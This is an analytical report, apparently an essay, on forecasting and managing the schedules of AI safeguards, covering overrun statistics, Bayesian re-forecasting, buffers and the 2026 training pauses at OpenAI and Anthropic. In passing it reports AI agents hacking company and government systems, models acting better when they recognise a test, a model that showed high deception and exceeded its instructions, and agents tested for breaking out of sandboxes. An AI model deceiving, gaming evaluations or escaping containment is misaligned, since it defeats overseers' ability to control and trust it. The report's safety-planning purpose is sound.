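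The standard that safeguards must meet also tends to rise. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. He says this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that broke into another company's systems, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. If he is right, a monitoring system designed for the agents of mid-2026 could be inadequate by the time it is ready.

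Tests go out of date for the same reason. METR reports that most tasks behind its main measure of AI ability took people eight hours or less, and that its expanded set was nearly saturated, so it has to build much longer ones. Models often recognise that they are being tested and behave better, which makes their normal behaviour harder to judge. An outside review therefore needs more preparation as AI improves, while the company has less time to wait for it.

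A safeguard team that relies on AI tools can also lose access to them. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Fable, the model behind the Bun rewrite, was unavailable for a time in 2026 because of US export controls. A model may also be withdrawn or restricted because it is dangerous, and the team would then lose its help when they need it most.

Policy could speed up safeguard work without speeding up the development of more capable models. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Safeguard teams could presumably use the new model during that time.

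The balance differs by safeguard. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Slowest part | If the capability comes early, the safeguard is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Attack tests and fixes | Somewhat earlier, if the required standard stays fixed |
| Monitoring of agents | Keeping up with new behaviour | About the same |
| Controls on model weights | Hardware and agreement between departments | About the same, or later if staff move |
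| Outside review | Hiring and building new tests | Later |
| Alignment of very capable models | Research | Unknown |

For most of these safeguards, it is roughly right to treat the date the AI capability arrives and the date the safeguard is finished as independent. A positive correlation seems reasonable only for a classifier with a fixed requirement and automated attack tests. Because a model usually needs several safeguards at once, a planner should generally use the correlation for the slowest one.

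### Research that nobody can schedule

Nobody yet knows how to build some safeguards, so there is no realistic planned duration to multiply by an overrun ratio. Gan instead estimates how much danger a month of safety research removes. If every chip is used for safety research, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, and the final model in his scenario needs almost six halvings. This gives the minimum of 17.2 months in the previous section. With only 30 months allowed, the overrun ratio can be at most about 1.74.

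Extra computing power speeds up safety research only modestly in this model. Giving safety research twenty times its usual share of chips makes it 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns. By contrast, capability research speeds up 28-fold over the 18 months at full speed, and models cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

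A company that slows down just enough to stay under the risk ceiling falls 12 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months behind if the research is half as productive, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. If the research removes no danger at all, slowing down can increase risk because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. In one such case, with fixed minimum shares of computing for customers and safety, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

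Gan derives the pace of research from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40% chance under a strict safety regime. He treats that regime as a one-year pause and calculates that a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this rate, and the 1.74 figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

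Gan also assumes at first that safety research does not become more productive as AI improves, although the companies hope that it will. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a one-year pause is still at the start. It moves to about month nine only if half of what researchers learn early also stops applying to later models. In that case, pausing at month nine cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at once, so a company gains little by putting off safety research until it has better AI to do it with.

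Amodei is more hopeful about what researchers can do in limited time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying models to prevent dangerous behaviour was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

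In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about the time needed, arguing that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people, even with AI speeding up their work, and he calls the companies' plans for that speed-up nebulous. He thinks the slowdown would need an international agreement because it would last much longer than the American lead over China.

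The two positions are partly compatible, since a year or two could greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. They conflict on whether companies and governments in one country, working carefully, could finish the safeguards. Neither side offers a baseline schedule that anyone could later check. Amodei also runs a company that would lose a lot of business in a long pause.

Lifland also estimates how much time the proposed measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three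 days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but all are far shorter than even Amodei's year or two.

Planners can work out how the dispute affects lead time without settling it. If a planner thinks the research has a 70% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of taking eight, the P50 is two years and the P80 is eight. The P80 stays at eight years as long as the chance of eight years is above 20%. No developer can start eight years ahead of a capability that Anthropic considers plausible in early 2027. For this kind of safeguard, the developer would have to delay the capability or rely on monitoring and access limits that still work if the model is misaligned.

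## Re-forecasting during the work and acting on a slip

A planner sets the initial gap based on how other projects went. Once work begins, the team's own progress is also evidence, and the planner can use it to correct the safeguard date while there is still time to act.

### Counting tests passed

Teams often report progress as months worked, which is easy to count but doesn't show how much work remains. The planner can instead list the tests the safeguard must pass, give each one a share of the planned duration, and count that share only once the safeguard passes the test, with no partial credit.

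Suppose that six months into a safeguard planned to take twelve, the team has passed tests that the plan allowed four months for. The ratio of actual to planned time is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Eight planned months remain, and at that pace they will take twelve, so the forecast finish is month 18.

**forecast finish = months elapsed + planned months remaining × ratio so far**

The forecast is misleading if the hard tests all come last. A team can build a classifier on schedule for ten months and then fail its attack test three times in a row. Attacking a rough prototype in month 3 reveals some of those problems earlier. If a new jailbreak later beats a classifier that passed its test in month 5, the planner should subtract the planned months credited for that test from the completed total, even though the team has lost no working time.

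### Combining progress with the record

Six months of work is a small sample, and a planner who relied on it alone would overreact to a good or bad start. Bayesian updating starts from a forecast based on past projects and adjusts it towards the current project's results, by an amount that depends on how reliable each is. *Bayesian Probabilistic Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and colleagues, 2026) applies this to building work. The method assigns each task a range of possible durations, revises the range as site reports and sensor readings come in, and simulates the whole project again.

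A planner can do a simpler version by hand. If they start with the lognormal from the earlier example (median ratio 1.3, σ 0.5) and treat six months of progress as equally reliable evidence, the updated median is √(1.3 × the ratio so far) and σ falls to 0.35. The forecast capability date is month 24.

| Planned months of tests passed by month 6 | Ratio so far | P50 finish | P80 finish | Chance of missing month 24 |
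|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (forecast at the start) | None | Month 16 | Month 24 | 19% |
| 6 | 1.0 | Month 13 | Month 15 | Under 1% |
| 4 | 1.5 | Month 17 | Month 21 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.0 | Month 21 | Month 26 | 27% |

The team with a ratio of 1.5 is well behind its plan, but it is more likely to be ready by month 24 than it seemed at the start, because six months of steady progress make a very long overrun less likely. This holds only if the remaining work resembles the work already done. If the attack tests are still to come, σ should probably stay at 0.5, which gives this team a 17% chance of missing the date.

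Even without test results, a planner can update the forecast using the time elapsed. In the earlier ten-month project, the average duration was 14.5 months. If the work is unfinished at month 11, the quickest outcome is no longer possible, and the average time remaining is 6.5 months. That average rises to 8 months at month 14 and 11 months at month 19. The expected finish of a late project can therefore move further away, as it did for the European AI standards.

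In simulated construction projects, Khoshkonesh and colleagues' method forecast completion better than a fixed schedule or a simulation that used only the initial estimates. Their model assumes that errors in site reports aren't biased in either direction. Safeguard teams probably underestimate how long their own work will take, which is another reason to update the forecast from tests passed rather than from the team's latest guess.

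### When to announce a new date

A forecast that changes every week helps the planner but disrupts everyone who has arranged their work around the date. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (Eddy, Yel and colleagues, 2026) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. NASA first announced a 2007 launch at a cost of $1 billion, but the telescope launched in 2021 at a cost of over $10 billion. An independent review found that a series of small date changes had disrupted other people's plans and added to the overrun.

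Eddy and colleagues treat announcing a completion date as a separate decision from forecasting it. In their model, a manager gets a new estimate each week and can keep the announced date or change it. The estimate's typical error is a third of the time remaining. A new estimate two months later than the announced date could therefore easily be noise when nine months remain, but is much harder to dismiss when three remain. Each change to the date also disrupts the work, adding no delay half the time, a week in 40% of cases and three weeks in 10%, or 0.7 weeks on average. A manager who moved the date ten times would add about seven weeks.

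In simulations of 1,000 projects of each size, from a quarter to a year long, the method reduced unnecessary changes by up to 75% compared with simpler rules, such as always announcing the latest estimate, and was at least as accurate. The reduction is to be expected, because the method penalizes each change. The researchers chose the penalties and delays themselves because they found no public data with regular updates on real projects.

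The model also treats a date that is a month too early as no worse than one a month too late. For a safeguard, an early date is worse, because people may release or train an AI model relying on it. A planner can avoid most of the conflict by keeping two dates, a forecast and an announced date. The person who decides about the gap sees the forecast every month. Everyone else sees the announced date, which changes only when the forecast has moved by more than about a third of the time remaining or crosses a limit that calls for action.

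### Fixing the triggers in advance

Such a limit works best if the developer sets it before the project starts, when no finished model is waiting. For example, if the limit were a 20% chance of missing the deadline, the team in the table above with a ratio of 1.5 would carry on, and the team with a ratio of 2.0 would have to respond.

A change in the capability forecast can set off the same trigger. If new test results move the forecast capability date from month 24 to month 20, the chance that the first of those teams misses the date rises from 9% to 26%, even though nothing has gone wrong with its work.

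Some responses to a slip also need a latest start date. Suppose the fallback is a crude filter that should take three months to build. Its P80 estimate is about six months, so the team has to start it by month 18, regardless of the monthly forecasts. If the team starts later, the fallback is likely to be late as well.

The rule should also cover cases where nobody is sure whether the project will miss its deadline. OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents is a good model. When its system raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Similarly, a schedule rule could require the developer to hold off on the next training run unless someone shows by month 18 that the chance of missing the deadline is below 20%.

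A team that knows the limit is 20% has a reason to report 19%, so somebody outside the team should do the calculation. The rule will also be plainly wrong in some cases, such as when only one minor test is outstanding. The developer can allow exceptions as long as a named person writes down the reason.

### How spare time disappears

Project managers call time set aside for overruns a buffer, and the gap is one. But people use a buffer whether or not anything goes wrong. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson observed in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available, which became known as Parkinson's law. As a small example, the students took twice as long to finish the same hour of computer work when their deadline was twice as far off.

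| How the buffer goes | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Work expands to fill it | Tasks end on their due dates and almost never early |
| The team puts off starting | Few tests passed in the first half, then a rush |
| Each task has hidden padding | Most tasks meet their dates, but the project is slower than similar ones |
| Someone resets the date | The ratio is near 1.0 against the latest date and climbs against the first |

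Delaying the start does the most damage in the example. A team with 24 months to complete a twelve-month plan has an 81% chance of finishing in time if it starts at once, but about 30% if it waits until month 12. The ratio doesn't include this delay if the planner counts from the actual start date, so the record needs the planned start date.

Work that expands to fill the available time is harder to distinguish from useful work, because a team that uses spare weeks to strengthen a classifier may be doing something valuable. A run of tasks that end exactly on their due dates, as two of Anthropic's goals did, suggests such expansion but doesn't prove it.

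### One buffer or several small ones

Where the spare months are placed matters, as well as how many there are. Suppose the twelve-month plan consists of five consecutive tasks of 2.4 months each, and each task's ratio independently follows the same lognormal. Padding each task to its own P80 gives it about 4.8 months, or 24 months in total.

If a task that ends early lets the next one start early, the chance of finishing all five within those 24 months is about 92%. If every task takes at least its full allowance, no time is saved to make up for delays, so the project is on time only if all five tasks stay within their allowances. The chance of that is 33%, the same as for the five parallel parts in the earlier example.

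Suppose instead that each task gets only its 2.4 months and the other twelve months are kept in one buffer after the last task. The chance of finishing within 24 months is then about 90%, even if no task finishes in less than 2.4 months. This advantage depends on the tasks running late for unrelated reasons. If a single cause slowed all five equally, the chance would be 80% under either arrangement.

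The best argument against a single buffer is that it is easy to see and therefore easy to cut. An executive who wants an earlier launch can reduce it from twelve months to six in one meeting, while padding scattered over fifty tasks tends to survive because nobody can find it. Someone defending the buffer needs to be able to state what the cut would do, which in this example is to raise the chance of being late from 19% to 39%.

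The holder should therefore be outside the team and should not be the person whose product is waiting. A safety officer or a board committee could do it. When a test fails, the team asks for time, and the holder records how much was given and why. A quick check that needs no statistics is to compare the share of planned work done with the share of the buffer used. If both are a quarter, then at that pace the team will finish on the capability date with no buffer left. If the share of the buffer used is larger, the project is heading for a miss.

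### More people, less scope, restricted use

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Managers usually think of doing this when a project slips, but newcomers have to learn the work from the people who are already behind, and a larger team spends more time coordinating. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twelve form 66.

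Whether Brooks's law holds depends on how much work is left. Suppose six engineers have six months of work left and the company adds six more. For two months the newcomers only learn, and the original six spend half their time teaching them. After that all twelve work on the project, with 15% of their time going to coordination. The job takes 4.9 months instead of six. If only two months of work were left, adding six engineers would stretch it to 2.6 months. In this invented case, adding them saves time only if more than about 3.4 months of work are left.

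Those are actual months remaining, though, and a late team is probably still underestimating. If it thinks it has two months left and its work takes 1.9 times as long as estimated, it has nearly four, and extra people would help slightly. Whether they help also depends on the kind of work. Several groups can attack a classifier separately with little coordination, but extra engineers can't make a hardware delivery come sooner.

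Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects such as alignment. People who already know the company's systems should need less teaching than new recruits. Moving them also takes effort away from the next model, which may delay the capability date a little. But the company has published no schedule for the safety projects that would show whether they sped up.

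Cutting scope usually works faster than adding people, but it can leave the overrun out of the project's record. A safeguard must also still protect after the cut, so a team can drop one of three planned dangers from a classifier's first version but not the attack test.

Interim restrictions limit what people can do with a model until the safeguard is ready. According to a passage from Amodei that Johnson quotes, Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and limited who could use it while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It opened a more limited and secure route for running code, then decided job by job what could resume. By 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still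 waiting.

These restrictions are themselves safeguards and can fail in the same ways as other safeguards. They also become harder to maintain the longer they last, since each exception seems reasonable to the person asking for it. Limits on ordinary use also do not prevent someone from stealing the weights.

### Delaying the capability in 2026

The last response is to hold back the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this more than once in 2026. They made two kinds of decision, which press accounts sometimes merge.

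| Company | What it held back | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Over after two weeks |
| OpenAI, from summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Over after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards; resumed 1 October |
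| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing, because it dropped the release |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest, if satisfied with progress |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the summer pause at Anthropic.

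Delaying training can push back the date a model gains a capability, but delaying its release can't, because the model already has the capability by then. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October launch. Its head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do. Cancelling the launch solves these problems outside the company but not inside it.

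The November decision at Anthropic shows why the wording matters. Johnson describes it as a six-week delay to a model's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. The pause in general releases was a separate decision. Anyone who took the six weeks as a release delay would conclude that the model already existed and that the capability date had passed.

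Delaying the model by six weeks helps modestly. In the table of forecasts above, the slowest team had a 27% chance of missing month 24. Moving the capability date back six weeks lowers that to 20%, about where it stood at the start. Even this reduction assumes that the delayed model would be the first to have the capability and that other research doesn't produce it sooner.

A halt can also slow work on the safeguards, since safety researchers use the same computers and often the same models. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first. A developer that stops everything at once without deciding what to restart first may lose some of the time it hoped to gain.

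### Pauses that end on a condition and pauses that end on a date

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The pause began about 20 September, making it 11 days long, or six if it began on 25 September, as Condon's account implies.

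In principle a condition is the better way to end a pause, because an overrun in the safeguard work automatically makes the pause longer. But no one can check whether a condition like "confident" has been met. OpenAI did run a test, but it set the test and judged the result itself. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

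Eleven days is short for security work. Perhaps the flaws were quick to fix, or most of the work had been under way since the summer, or the standard was lower than the statement suggested. An outsider can't tell which without a test written down when the pause began. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again, so it doesn't regard the safeguards as finished.

A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy to check, and staff, customers and rivals can plan around it. But it assumes the work will take as long as planned, which is the error that makes safeguards late. If Anthropic estimates six weeks for its security and alignment work and overruns like the blended reference class, whose P80 is about 1.9 times the estimate, the work could take 11 weeks. A pause ending in January would then end about five weeks too soon.

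Anthropic's version combines the two. The date is a minimum, and Amodei wrote that the company could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That avoids the worst fault of a fixed date. However, being satisfied is as loose a standard as being confident, and the company will decide while its researchers and computers are waiting. A firmer version would name the tests in November and have someone outside the training team report in January which ones the company had passed.

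A condition without a date has the opposite problem. If the safeguard turns out to be impossible, the pause either never ends or ends when somebody weakens the condition. Regular review dates help. At each one, the developer re-forecasts the remaining work, and after a set number of failures it must choose another approach or admit that the model will not go ahead.

### What the delays cost

Neither company has given a financial cost for its delays. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its two training pauses totaled about 25 days in roughly three months, not counting the largest run, which stayed on hold longer. Monitoring also permanently adds computing equal to about a fifth of what the monitored work uses.

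Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. He also says that Anthropic has accepted costly delays to commercial releases and to its own use of its models. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage.

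How much a delay shortens a lead depends on what rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost six weeks relative to Chinese developers but almost no time relative to OpenAI, its closest competitor.

Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work on those models. A third replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. A training plan dated before the decision would show whether the delay was real.
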